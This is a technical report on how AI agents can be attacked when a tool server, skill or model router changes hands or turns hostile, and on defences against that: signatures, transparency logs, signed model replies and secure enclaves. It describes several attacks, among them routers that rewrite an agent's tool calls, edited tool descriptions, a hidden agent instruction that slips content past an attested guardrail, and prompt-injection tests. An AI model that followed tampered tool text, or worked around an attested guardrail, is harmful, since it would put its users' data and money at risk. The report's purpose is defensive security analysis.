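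*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) combines signatures with pinning. The client checks the signature, then looks up the version the user approved. It asks the user to approve again if the version number is higher or if the content has changed under the same number. Whether it accepts an older version depends on its policy. This matters because a hostile host can serve an old definition that has a known flaw but still carries a valid signature.

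A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add to but not secretly rewrite. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash represents the whole record, and the operator signs that final hash. To prove that the record contains the PDF tool's definition, the log supplies the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the final one. For a log with a million entries, this proof needs only about 20 hashes. A second proof shows that today's record contains all of yesterday's, in the same order.

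Together, pinning, signatures and public logs prove that the definition is on the public record and that nobody has altered the record since the last check. Xie and colleagues use a formal definition under which no attacker can make two honest readers accept different contents at the same position in the log. In practice, readers have to compare the signed hashes they receive, or a dishonest log operator could show them different histories. Someone also has to read the entries, because the log doesn't check whether a definition is malicious.

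A reproducible build gives identical output from the same source code. Outsiders can compile the conversion program themselves and compare the result's hash with that of the published program. A match proves that the published program came from that source, so anyone who has reviewed the source has in effect reviewed the program. The match doesn't prove that the source is harmless, or that a remote server is running that program.

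### Five changes and what catches them

The table shows which method would catch each change if the conversion tool's operator turned hostile, assuming the tool runs on the operator's own server.

| Change | Pinning | Signature | Transparency log | Reproducible build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited description | Yes | Only if the editor lacks the signing key | Yes, if someone reads the entries | No |
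| New server code behind the same description | No | No | No | No |
| Signing key sold with the business | No | No | No | No |
| Different content for different users | Only if the user approved another version earlier | No | Yes, if clients reject unlogged definitions and someone reads the entries | No |
| Rewritten outside document | Only if the client pins the document too | No | No | No |

Signatures don't catch an edited description when the operator owns the key, because the operator signs the new text. A log records the edit, but a reader may not notice it until an agent has followed the new text. Reproducible builds can miss the edit because the description may come from a server setting, as it can with GitHub's MCP server.

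None of these methods detects a change to a tool's code, because the hash, the signature and the log entry cover only its description. Bhatt and colleagues describe a wallpaper tool that keeps its name and version number but starts searching the user's documents for financial information. They suggest adding a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. That would reveal a new input or output, but a server can copy every file to a stranger without changing the contract. A reproducible build doesn't help because the operator can publish one program and run another. If the program runs on the user's own machine, the client can pin its files too, which would have flagged the hostile update to postmark-mcp.

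When a business sells its signing key, neither the content nor the key changes, so pinning, signatures and public logs can't detect the sale. Pinning would catch the buyer's first edit to the description, and a log would publicly record the date of that edit.

An operator that shows different customers different definitions of the same tool can sign every version, so signatures don't expose the difference. Pinning lets an existing customer detect a changed definition, but a new customer has nothing to compare with unless customers share hashes with each other. A public log is the strongest of these defenses against this attack. If clients reject any definition that isn't in the log, the operator has to publish the one meant for its victim, and anyone monitoring the log can see both versions. But the log covers only definitions, so the operator could still give one customer false results.

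AIR rewrote the page that its landing-page skill linked to, but left the link unchanged. A signature or log entry for the skill would have covered the link but not the page's contents. A client could also pin the page, but would then reject every legitimate correction until somebody approved it.

### The cost of fixed content

Browsers have had a form of pinning, called subresource integrity, for years. A site's author writes the expected hash of an outside script into the page, and the browser refuses to run the script if the downloaded file's hash differs. This works well for a numbered release of a library, which should never change.

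Pinning did not suit polyfill.io, whose code varied by browser, so one expected hash would have blocked the script for most visitors. A site owner can list several acceptable hashes, but the list soon becomes too long to manage. If a service offered only ten features, and a browser could need any combination of them, there would be 1,024 possible files. Every bug fix would require a new list on every site. Site owners could instead have hosted one fixed file with all the polyfills they needed, which the buyer of polyfill.io could not have changed. Visitors with modern browsers would have downloaded code they didn't need, and the owners would have had to install fixes themselves.

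Agents face the same trade-off. A tool's description can usually stay fixed for months, so pinning it does little harm. Pinning tool descriptions also became easier in July, when the Model Context Protocol stopped tool lists from varying between connections. Pinning a search result or today's exchange rate would defeat the purpose of asking for it. Documentation falls in between. A skill's author can copy a page into the skill so that the pin covers it, but the copy will gradually go out of date.

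### Signed tools and skills in practice

DataStax, a database company, already pins its MCP tools by keeping a file of their hashes in its code repository. If a tool's definition no longer matches its hash, the automated build fails and reviewers see the difference. The check seems to run when developers change the repository, so a running agent would need its own check to catch an edit made between builds.

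A proposal, SEP-1766, would add digest pinning to MCP itself. *ADR-004* from MCP Hangar, an MCP gateway, records a decision to build the feature before the proposal was ratified, accepting that the final format might differ.

Signatures are less settled. Bhatt and colleagues published demonstration code with their 2025 proposal. *MCPS* (Sharif, March 2026) proposes signatures covering the full tool definition, along with signed messages and protection against replayed ones. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Sharif revised it in August, and it expires in February 2027. *SMCP*, a similar proposal, adds real-time revocation of credentials. This would help after a theft, but after a sale the buyer may be the one entitled to revoke them.

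Assay's *ADR-011* (2026) lists signing and checking tool definitions with local keys as delivered, but lists checks against a public transparency log as still pending in February. With the delivered features, users can confirm who signed a definition, but not that other users received the same one.

A registry could distribute the keys. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes one that checks each developer's signature against their identity and stores public keys, signed definitions and a history of changes. Clients would refuse any tool that differed from the registry's record. The survey notes that standard MCP implementations often lack such a registry. Whoever controlled the registry could also replace a developer's key, so the registry would need a transparency log of its own.

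A developer could sign a skill's folder in the same way. Anyone who checked the signature could then tell if a directory had altered the skill, or if a republished copy of Moltbook's skill did not come from Moltbook. A signature would not have stopped AIR, which published its own skill and could have signed it. There seem to be no public figures on how many MCP servers sign their tools or how many skill directories require signatures, so it would be unwise to assume that an unfamiliar tool is signed.

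### Signed replies from model providers

A signature could also keep an agent from acting on tool calls that a router has rewritten. The provider would sign each reply, and software on the user's machine would check the signature before the agent acted. Signing the whole reply would cause false alarms, because routers often reorder fields or change spacing, and either would invalidate the signature without changing the meaning.

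Luo and colleagues designed a scheme called sign-c that signs only the parts that determine what the agent does. It reduces a reply to its ordered tool calls, each with an identifier, a name and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. If *q* is the request, *c* the part of the reply the agent will execute, κ the conversion to standard form and *H* a hash function, the provider signs

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩,

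where *s* identifies the session and *t* the turn.

A small program running alongside the agent computes *b* from the request sent and the reply received, then checks the signature. If the model returned a call to install lodash and the router substituted another package, the hash of *c* differs and the program discards the call. Because *b* also covers the request, the program can detect whether the router altered it. The session and turn numbers prevent the router from reusing an old signed reply.

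The program must also be set up beforehand to require signatures on this provider's replies, or the router could remove the signatures. The program either comes with the provider's key or downloads it directly from the provider's website. The router can still block a reply, but the user will notice. This protection fails if the router's operator also supplied the checking program.

In tests with a signing service the researchers ran themselves, sign-c blocked every altered reply, including 353 from the APPS programming problems and 58 from the Django bug fixes. It accepted all 694 legitimate replies in another benchmark. It added about three milliseconds to model calls that typically took almost 18 seconds, so the delay is unlikely to be what deters providers.

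The scheme does not sign ordinary prose, so a router could still change the agent's closing message or its explanation of a risky step, which might persuade a user to approve the step. Agents that run code embedded in free text would need an extended version of the scheme.

### Streaming and format conversion

Most providers can stream a reply so that the user can start reading before the model has finished. A signature over the whole reply arrives too late to protect what the user has already read. It can still protect tool calls, because the harness can wait for the signature before running them.

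Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes linking the pieces in a chain. Each piece is hashed together with its position to give *H*ᵢ, and each link combines that hash with the previous link:

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*ᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the two values and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The chain starts from a hash of the request. Removing, adding, changing or reordering a piece changes the final value, which the provider signs. The provider can also sign checkpoints along the way, so that if the stream breaks off, the client knows which part it can trust.

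Conversion is harder. Many routers translate between providers' formats or merge a stream into a single reply. Luo and colleagues designed their standard form to fit both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, but they tested it only on reordered fields and changed spacing, not on reassembled streams or translation between providers.

Guan proposes that the router sign a receipt for each conversion, linking the hash of the original to the hash of the result. The client accepts receipts only from routers it trusts. This accommodates honest routers, but Guan acknowledges that a receipt doesn't prove the conversion was correct. A trusted router that turned hostile could sign a receipt for a malicious rewrite, and the client might never see the original. It would probably be safer for the router to pass on the signed original and let the user's machine convert it.

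Guan lists several things that even a perfect signature can't prove, including that the answer is true, that the provider added no hidden prompt, and that a particular model produced the reply.

### Who signs replies today

No large provider appears to offer signed replies that an agent can verify. Liu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the client and the model. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they recommended signed replies as the fix.

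Anthropic has a mechanism that looks similar. Its models return an encrypted record of their reasoning in a signature field. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that when the client sends this record back, the API uses it to verify that Claude produced the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a second check, that the instructions, tools and messages before the reasoning have not changed. This second check applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2. It is meant to stop competitors from extracting the reasoning to train their own models.

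This check does little against a hostile router because Anthropic, not the agent, runs it, and only when the next request arrives. By then the agent may have executed the altered command. The router also handles traffic in both directions, so it could restore the original text before forwarding the conversation.

Some smaller services do sign replies. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature on every EigenAI response that covers the model's name, the prompt and the output. The signature proves that Eigen Labs vouched for all three, but the customer must still trust the company about which model ran. Phala, which routes requests to models in secure hardware, issues a signed receipt with hashes of the exact request and response. Ordinary client software doesn't check these receipts, so a developer who only enters Phala's address in an agent's settings gets no protection from them.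 Phala also warns that tools and MCP servers need separate checks.

Signed receipts are harder to use through an intermediary such as NanoGPT, which resells access to models. Its supplier RedPill signs receipts, but NanoGPT normally rebuilds replies that aren't streamed, so those replies no longer match their receipts. Customers can request an "exact" mode, but they then lose automatic repair of faulty tool calls, retries of empty replies and the option of switching to another supplier. Streamed replies mostly match already, but customers can check them only at the end and can't verify a stream that breaks off. In NanoGPT's tests, the receipts were gone within a day.

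NanoGPT also adapts each request before forwarding it, and the receipt covers the adapted version. A customer can therefore use the receipt to confirm that a reply came back unaltered, but the receipt alone can't confirm that the model received the question they asked.

A common standard might reduce these problems. The IETF (2026) hosts a July draft for an "Attested Inference Receipt", which would link a model's identity to hashes of the request and response in a form that outsiders could check. Secure hardware would sign the receipt, so the receipt would be only as trustworthy as the evidence about what that hardware was running.

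## What can secure hardware prove about a host?

Hashes, signatures and reproducible builds can identify a published program, but they can't show which program an operator is running on its own server. A secure enclave is an area of a machine, isolated by the processor, that is designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs in it. Enclaves come with remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which program is running inside. A client can check this statement before sending the host anything.

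### Checking an enclave step by step

Suppose a developer wants to send prompts through a router that runs in an enclave. The operator loads the router program, and the platform computes a hash, called the measurement, of everything loaded. Changing a single line of code changes the measurement. The program creates a key pair for encrypted connections, and the private key stays inside the enclave.

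The developer's client connects to the enclave and sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The enclave passes the nonce and a hash of its connection certificate to the platform, which returns a signed statement, called a quote, containing the measurement, the nonce and the hash. The signing key traces back to a company such as Intel, AMD or Amazon.

The client checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. It also checks that the nonce is the one it just sent, so that the operator can't reuse a quote from before it changed the program. Finally, it checks that the certificate hash matches the current connection. Without this check, the operator could pass on a genuine quote from an enclave running the expected program while reading the traffic on another machine. The client sends the prompt only if all these checks pass.

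If the expected measurement comes solely from the operator's website, a match proves only that the operator is running a program it chose. The client needs a way to connect the measurement to source code that somebody has read.

### How AEGIS seals a router

Xie and colleagues followed these steps in AEGIS, their design for a router whose operator can't read or change the traffic. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) uses the name AEGIS for a different system, which attests whether an agent's actions fit its authorised job.

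The enclave contains only the part of the router that handles messages. This relay decrypts the client's request, passes the body unchanged to the model provider over a new encrypted connection, and returns the reply unchanged. The relay includes a fixed list of provider addresses. Customer accounts, provider keys, billing and the choice of provider stay with the operator's ordinary software on the untrusted host.

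The enclave and the host exchange 18 fields in two calls. In the first call, the enclave sends the host the customer's router key, and the host returns the name of an approved provider and a key for it. In the second, the enclave reports token counts and other usage figures. No field can carry message text or a network address, so the host can choose among approved providers but can't redirect a prompt to itself.

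Putting the whole router in the enclave would also hide the traffic. But the measurement would then cover a large, frequently changing program, which few customers could check. With AEGIS, the operator can update its billing software without changing the measurement.

Xie and colleagues call their procedure for establishing the expected measurement "Audit, Reproduce, Pin, Attest". The operator first publishes the relay's source code *s*, its build recipe *R* and the resulting measurement *m*. It signs this record and enters it in a transparency log. The customer then takes four steps:

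1. Audit: read the source, or have a coding agent read it, and check the signature and the log entry.
2. Reproduce: build the program and confirm that Build(*s*, *R*) = *m*.
3. Pin: store *m* as the only acceptable measurement.
4. Attest: at the start of each session, have a small program on the customer's machine request a quote, and release the prompt only if the quote contains the pinned measurement.

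### What AEGIS guarantees

The confidentiality guarantee takes the form of a guessing game. The host knows two possible requests, *b*₀ and *b*₁, and the client sends one of them according to a coin flip β. The host watches everything it can and makes a guess β′. The guarantee is that

|Pr[β′ = β] − ½| ≤ negl(λ),

where λ is a security parameter, roughly the length of the keys, and negl(λ) becomes vanishingly small as λ grows. In other words, the host can do almost no better than guess at random. The two requests must look the same from outside, with equal lengths, timing, token counts and so on. If one is much longer than the other, the host can tell them apart, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

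The second guarantee is faithful relay. If the client sends the request *b* and the provider receives *b*′, and if the provider returns the reply *r* and the client accepts *r*′, then

Pr[*b*′ ≠ *b* or *r*′ ≠ *r*] ≤ negl(λ).

The host can make a request fail, but it can't get the client to accept an altered reply or treat a truncated stream as complete.

Unlike signed replies, AEGIS also stops the operator from copying secrets out of requests, protects each piece of a streamed reply as it arrives, and needs no cooperation from the provider.

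The proofs assume that the hardware works and that the relay's code follows its design. Xie and colleagues support the second assumption with code review and tests, but they leave a full machine-checked proof that the relay leaks nothing to future work.

### Tests, audits and speed

Xie and colleagues ran the four known classes of router attack against an ordinary router, and all four succeeded. AEGIS blocked all of them. This is effectively one result, because every attack depended on reading the traffic, which the host could no longer do. They also tried to redirect requests to an attacker's address and to replace the certificate after the client had checked it, and both failed. When they captured the host's network traffic during a live session, they found neither the prompt nor the reply in readable form.

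A customer has to trust 851 lines of AEGIS's code. By a broader count that the researchers applied to both systems, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the closest open-source alternative has 10,434. The alternative also selects providers and handles payments inside its enclave.

To test whether customers could realistically audit the relay, the researchers planted ten faults in a minimal version and gave it to two coding agents. Claude Code found all ten. Codex found eight, missing an error in a provider's address and a case where the host could control the model named in a request. Neither agent raised a false alarm about the clean version.

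This is encouraging, but a hostile author could spend much more time disguising a single fault than someone preparing ten for a test could spend on each. An agent that audits a router should also connect to its model without going through that router, since a hostile router could otherwise rewrite the audit.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests. The same relay running as an ordinary program added 3.7, so the protection accounted for about 2 milliseconds, compared with roughly a second for a typical model call. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte one. Coding agents that resend their full history would be delayed more than chatbots, but the model call would still take far longer than the relay.

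### What a valid quote leaves open

A valid quote, like a matching hash, identifies the code but does not show that it is harmless. If the published code sends a copy of every prompt to the operator, only the audit can reveal it.

The size and timing of messages can also reveal some of their content. Earlier research reconstructed streamed replies from the lengths of their encrypted tokens. Xie and colleagues point out that a router's operator is better placed to do this than an ordinary eavesdropper, because it already handles every connection and can send known prompts through its own accounts to train a reconstruction model. AEGIS doesn't yet pad messages to a standard size, but its enclave could, and the operator couldn't turn the padding off without changing the measurement.

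The operator also sees each customer's router key, so it can refuse or delay one customer's requests and serve everyone else normally.

AEGIS also assumes that the model provider is honest. The provider decrypts every prompt, so AEGIS would not have protected prompts from the three compromised inference providers that Dragos found. The host also chooses which of its accounts with the provider to use, so if the provider lets account holders look up past requests, the operator could probably read the prompts there without accessing the enclave.

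Finally, the customer has to trust the company behind the hardware. The AEGIS prototype runs on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave service, and Amazon signs the quotes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, points out that Nitro doesn't encrypt memory as Intel's and AMD's enclaves do, so it doesn't protect against an Amazon insider with physical access. Nitro is still a good choice for many customers. For example, a small router company that rents a server from Amazon can't enter the data centre, so a customer who distrusts the router company only has to trust Amazon.

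### When the host owns the machine

Other operators own their servers. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that such an operator could use against enclaves on Intel or AMD processors. In all three, the attacker fits a device between the server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Disclosed | Hardware affected | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel's SGX on third-generation Xeon servers; AMD's SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
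| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel's SGX on third-generation Xeon servers | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel's SGX and TDX on newer Xeon servers; AMD's SEV-SNP, including on Zen 5 processors | Under $1,000 |

KU Leuven, one of the universities behind Battering RAM, reports that the team extracted sensitive information from highly protected cloud servers. WireTap and TEE.fail, the two more expensive attacks, also broke attestation. According to the Ritual employee's post, the WireTap researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes, and TEE.fail took about 15.

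An attacker with such a key can sign a quote for a program that isn't running in an enclave. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, took theirs from an Intel machine that had every security update, and used it to defeat dstack, Phala's software for running programs in enclaves. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, so they ran a chat interface for a language model without any protection while its checks passed. An agent that connected to that service and followed every step of the attestation procedure would have sent its prompts to an unprotected machine.

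The chip makers don't regard this as a fault they have to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), published on the day of the disclosure, says that such physical attacks remain out of scope for Intel. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) takes a similar position on the Battering RAM attack and announces no planned mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

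That position is reasonable for a large cloud company's data centre, where guards and cameras make it hard for an outsider to attach anything to a server. But many people use enclaves because they don't trust the operator, and a malicious operator that owns the building also controls the guards. A company that buys a small hosting business gets its servers along with its customers, and the equipment for these attacks would add very little to the purchase price.

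In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that forging a quote doesn't always require physical access. On Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, someone who controls the host's software and firmware can forge quotes that report any firmware version, including the latest, so a client that insists on up-to-date firmware would accept them. The paper demonstrates the attack only on Milan, and a client could avoid it by refusing quotes from those processors.

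### Proving who holds the machine

An ordinary Intel or AMD quote doesn't identify who has the machine. According to the Ritual employee's post, Amazon's and Microsoft's attestation tied a machine to their clouds, but a standard Intel quote from Google's cloud would have looked the same as one from a server in somebody's basement.

Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsements to fill this gap. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The client compares the machine identifier in this statement with the one that comes with the quote. Intel is still building the software. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced a first version that extracts machine identifiers but can't yet produce the signed statements.

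Bronk and colleagues advise owners to keep an endorsement's validity period short, but Intel's tool sets it to five years by default, and the format has no built-in way to revoke an endorsement early. If a company sold a server after one year, the old endorsement could remain valid for another four. An honest seller could prevent this with a factory reset, which gives the machine a new identifier.

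*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a similar system that also covers AMD and Arm processors. An organisation issues a certificate for each of its chips and revokes the certificate when it sells or retires the machine. Checking the certificate took about five milliseconds on Intel hardware. The system handles the sale of a server well, provided clients check the list of revoked certificates.

The certificates offer much less protection when a whole company is sold. The servers stay where they are, and the key that signs the certificates normally passes to the buyer, who has no reason to revoke anything. Sakurai also leaves out attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. The certificates can therefore assure someone who trusts the hardware's owner that a service runs on that hardware, but they don't help if the owner turns hostile.

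### Protecting the whole agent or the model

AEGIS assumes the harness runs on the customer's own machine. If another company runs the agent, protecting the router isn't enough, and the agent itself has to go into an enclave.

Jin, Duan and colleagues did this with OpenClaw in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), so that users could confirm that an agent's replies had passed through a particular guardrail, a program that screens what the agent receives and produces. The quote contains the guardrail's measurement and Hash(*x*, *r*), where *x* is the user's message and *r* is the reply. The measurement failed to match in all ten trials in which the researchers changed one line of the guardrail, and the hash failed to match in all 100 trials in which they altered a reply.

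With this protection, the agent took 25–38% longer to reply, and the server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, about 18.5 times as much. Most of the extra cost was for memory, because a Nitro enclave has to hold the program's whole operating environment in RAM.

The measurement also left out the agent. The agent's developer could keep its instructions private by loading them after the platform had measured the guardrail. The developer could therefore write instructions designed to get bad content past the guardrail without invalidating the quote. Even without such instructions, the content-safety guardrail caught only 54% of unsafe material. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their method as proof of safety.

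Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, protect more of the system. Their design, Omega, runs several agents and an open model in one confidential virtual machine, an enclave large enough for a complete operating system. The virtual machine is connected to an Nvidia H100 processor with its own protected mode. The attested identity covers the agent and the model as well as the platform. Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, but Omega can store and reuse most of these results.

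Omega also checks every tool call against a policy inside the enclave. A hostile host would have to change the attested program or break the hardware to switch this check off. In tests with malicious instructions in the agent's prompt, about 98% of attacks succeeded without the policies and none succeeded with them, although blocking one group of attacks depended on the user refusing a request. The researchers wrote the policies for the attacks they were testing, so a new kind of attack might get through. The prototype they tested lacked the planned isolation between agents, and their threat model excludes physical attacks.

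Running the model itself in protected hardware now slows it only slightly if the software is set up well. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on H100 processors. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a 1–3% loss on the newer B200, but 30–40% with unadjusted standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, though the earlier H100 results make theirs plausible. Their figures exclude attestation, which took about 1.2 seconds on an H200 system in *EnclaveX* (2026). Protected mode can also limit busy servers more than average losses suggest. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the larger of two models could reach its capacity with fewer simultaneous requests in protected mode.

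| What runs in the enclave | Who else can read the prompt | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| The router's relay (AEGIS) | The model provider | About 2 milliseconds per small request |
| An agent and its guardrail, with the model outside (Jin and colleagues) | The agent's developer and the model provider | Replies take 25–38% longer; the server costs 18.5 times as much |
| Agents and the model together (Omega) | Outside tools, for whatever the agent sends them | Each turn takes 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, which are lighter |
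| The model only | Whoever runs the agent | 1–8% lower throughput when well configured |

The choice between a verifiable model service and a protected router often depends on which model the principal needs. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Tinfoil and Privatemode let a client verify the software that serves a model before sending a prompt, but the client can use only the models those services host. A protected router can reach an ordinary commercial provider, but that provider can read everything the router sends it.

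Phala and RedPill already sell access through attested routers. But according to Xie and colleagues, clients of these services verify the enclave only after sending the prompt, which is too late to protect any secret in the prompt.

### What a client sees after a sale

Suppose the company behind an AEGIS router is sold, and the buyer wants to read the prompts. The buyer adds code to the relay that copies each request to its own server. To run the new version, it has to restart the enclave, which destroys the old connection key and ends every session. When a client reconnects, the quote contains a measurement that doesn't match the pinned one. The client reports an error and sends nothing, so even a developer who hasn't heard about the sale learns of the code change before losing any data.

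A patient buyer would publish the new version, sign it with the key acquired from the seller, and enter it in the public log. Customers who audit and rebuild each release might then find the added lines. But Xie and colleagues also allow clients to skip the rebuild and accept any measurement signed by a key they already trust. This saves work while the owner is honest, but after a sale such a client would accept the buyer's version without warning.

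| What the new owner does | What the client sees |
|---|---|
| Runs an altered relay without publishing it | A measurement that doesn't match, before any prompt leaves the machine |
| Publishes and signs the altered relay | A new version to audit, or nothing if the client accepts every signed release |
| Keeps the relay but changes the billing or account software | Nothing |
| Keeps the relay and studies the size and timing of messages | Nothing |
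| Moves an unchanged program to its own Intel or AMD server and breaks the enclave physically | Nothing in an ordinary quote; a different chip identity if the client checks for one |
| Refuses to serve one customer | Failed requests |

If the buyer leaves the relay unchanged, the quotes look the same as they did before the sale. On sound hardware, an unnoticed sale is less worrying than it would be with an ordinary router, because the buyer still can't read or rewrite messages passing through the relay. But the buyer does inherit the customers' router keys and the record of who sent how much to which provider, and can start collecting message sizes from the first day.

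In the design by Jin and colleagues, a new owner could replace the agent's instructions without touching the guardrail, and users who checked the attestation quote would still see the measurement they expected. Omega would give the altered agent a different identity, but a client would notice the change only if it had pinned the old identity. That client would also have to review every honest update to the agent.

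## What should principals do before and after a platform changes hands?

A buyer who doesn't change a platform's published code may not trigger any of the technical checks. Principals therefore have to limit what a hostile owner could do, and decide how they will respond to news of a sale, in advance. They can judge which precautions are worth taking by roughly estimating the expected loss.

### Estimating the loss

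Let *h* be the chance that a platform turns hostile in a given year, *L* the immediate loss if it does, *r* the further loss each month, and *T* the number of months until the principal detects it. The expected yearly loss is

*h*(*L* + *rT*).

Suppose a company's agent uses one outside tool server with a 1% yearly chance of turning hostile. A hostile owner could take $100,000 worth of money and data at once, then $20,000 a month for the eight months before the company detects it. The expected loss is 0.01 × ($100,000 + $160,000), or $2,600 a year. If detection took about a week (*T* = 0.25 months), the expected loss would fall to $1,050 a year.

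After that, even instant detection would save only another $50, because the immediate loss makes up $1,000 of the remaining $1,050. Halving *L* would save $500. Limiting the agent's credentials to reduce *L* usually lowers *r* too. The table shows the effect if narrower credentials cut both by 80%.

| Precaution | *L* | *r* | *T* | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $20,000 | 8 | $2,600 |
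| Faster detection | $100,000 | $20,000 | 0.25 | $1,050 |
| Narrower credentials | $20,000 | $4,000 | 8 | $520 |
| Both | $20,000 | $4,000 | 0.25 | $210 |

All of these figures are invented, and *h* is the hardest to replace with a real one. WordPress.org lists more than 78,000 plugins and themes, but nobody publishes how many change owners each year, so the number of known attacks doesn't give a rate. In 2020, before the sale of Essential Plugin, a reviewer with ten years on the plugins team called malicious takeovers "a rare event" in the comments on WP Tavern's *Should WordPress Notify Users of Plugin Ownership Changes?*. The reviewer could count only the takeovers somebody had noticed.

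Without precautions, the company's expected loss would be $260 a year if *h* were 0.1% and $26,000 if it were 10%. Changing *h* changes how much the company should spend, but not the order of the rows in the table, because *h* multiplies every row equally. Narrower credentials reduce the loss from a hostile turn by $208,000, so if they cost $1,500 a year, they pay for themselves when *h* is above about 0.7%. A small company might buy them at a lower *h*, since it could survive many years of $2,600 losses but not one loss of $260,000.

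*T* should count only the months in which the owner does harm. The example's eight months would fit an owner who quietly copies data from the start, but would be too long for Essential Plugin, whose backdoor was inactive for nearly all of its eight months.

### Limits to set in advance

A narrow credential might let an agent read one project's files but not the rest of the company's. Agent software often makes it difficult to limit access this way. *Skills registry threat models* (2026) explains that a skill runs with whatever command, file and network permissions the user has already approved for the session. A new version of a skill can also add a secret, such as a cloud account key, to the list it needs, and most loaders accept the addition without prompting the user. A principal can still limit access by giving each platform its own account with only the permissions that platform needs.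 Setup takes perhaps a day or two, and some jobs will fail because the agent lacks a permission nobody expected it to need.

Short-lived credentials help mainly after the principal disconnects from the platform, because stolen keys soon stop working. While the platform stays connected, a hostile owner receives each new key as it is issued, so an hourly key protects little more than a permanent one. The service that renews the keys has to be outside the platform, or the owner could keep renewing them. If that service fails overnight, the agent stops too.

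Principals should also set spending limits somewhere the platform can't change them, such as at the bank or the model provider. A limit of $500 a day caps direct theft at about $15,000 a month, but it will sometimes delay a legitimate purchase, and it doesn't protect data.

Requiring a person's approval can stop an irreversible payment or deletion, but it gets expensive. If an agent asks for approval ten times a working day and each request takes two minutes, reviewing them takes about 80 hours a year. At $50 an hour that costs $4,000, more than the expected loss in the example. Asking only about the largest action of the day would cost $400 a year, and the person would be more likely to read the request.

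The principal can check important results through a second route that the operator doesn't control, such as phoning a supplier to confirm its bank details or looking up a package version directly at the registry. Checking one result in 20 adds about 5% to the number of lookups, and investigating disagreements takes additional time.

Harm continues after detection until the principal disconnects, so leaving quickly also shortens it. The WP World's *When a Trusted WordPress Plugin Changes Owners* (2026) suggests that site owners ask whether they have a reasonable replacement if a plugin disappears tomorrow. A principal can test a replacement platform by running a normal day's work on it once a year. This takes a day of staff time and perhaps a second subscription, and the replacement may lack some features. The WP World also recommends keeping fewer plugins, which is less convenient but removes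 the risk from the plugins a site drops.

### When a platform is sold

News of a sale should raise the principal's estimate of *h*. If it rises from 1% to 5%, the unprotected company's expected loss goes from $2,600 to $13,000 a year, which easily justifies a few days of work.

The first step is to suspend automatic updates, because a hostile release can come quickly. QuickLens's came 16 days after its listed owner changed. Suspending updates also delays security fixes. *Protect The Shire* (2026), WordPress.org's announcement of new protections, predicts a year of tension between updating fast and holding back, both for the sake of security. A principal can reduce this conflict by reviewing urgent fixes first and new features later. The principal can't freeze a remote tool server, and so has to disconnect it or restrict what the agent sends to it during the review.

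Principals should review the first release under the new owner line by line against the last one under the old owner. This comparison would have exposed Essential Plugin's backdoor. They should also read the new terms, especially on what the buyer may do with stored data and who pays for damage. Moltbook's new terms reportedly left users to pay. Principals who hear about the sale before it closes can ask the seller to delete old transcripts, which would otherwise pass to the buyer.

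Whoever approved the platform should then decide again whether to use it, as if it came from an unknown supplier. If they keep it, they should replace its credentials with narrower ones. Issuing new keys with the same permissions would shut out the seller's former staff and anyone else with a copy of the old keys, but the buyer would receive the new keys.

A clean first release doesn't show that later ones will be safe. *Why Browser Extension Ownership Transfers are Enabling Malicious Code Injection* (Tran, 2026) describes ShadyPanda, a campaign whose operators published or bought harmless browser extensions, left some of them clean for years, and then turned them into malware through updates. About 4.3 million people had installed the extensions. Tran recommends continuous monitoring, which Tran's employer, Spin.AI, sells, but the example still supports keeping the tighter limits in place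 after the review ends.

### After confirmed hostility

Removing a hostile platform stops it from doing anything new, but does not undo the changes it has already made. After WordPress.org's forced update, the attacker's code was still in the configuration files of sites infected through Essential Plugin. The backdoor had also created a file called wp-comments-posts.php, one letter away from the name of a genuine WordPress file. Deleting the plugin would have left both in place.

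mySites.guru's *The WordPress Plugin You Trusted Was Sold to an Attacker* therefore advises owners of infected sites to clean the configuration file, delete the fake one, scan everything else for further malware and replace all administrator credentials. It also recommends removing the plugins entirely, since WordPress.org will never update them again. Anchor Hosting instead gave its customers patched copies without the backdoor module. This kept their sites working, but left them with software that nobody was maintaining.

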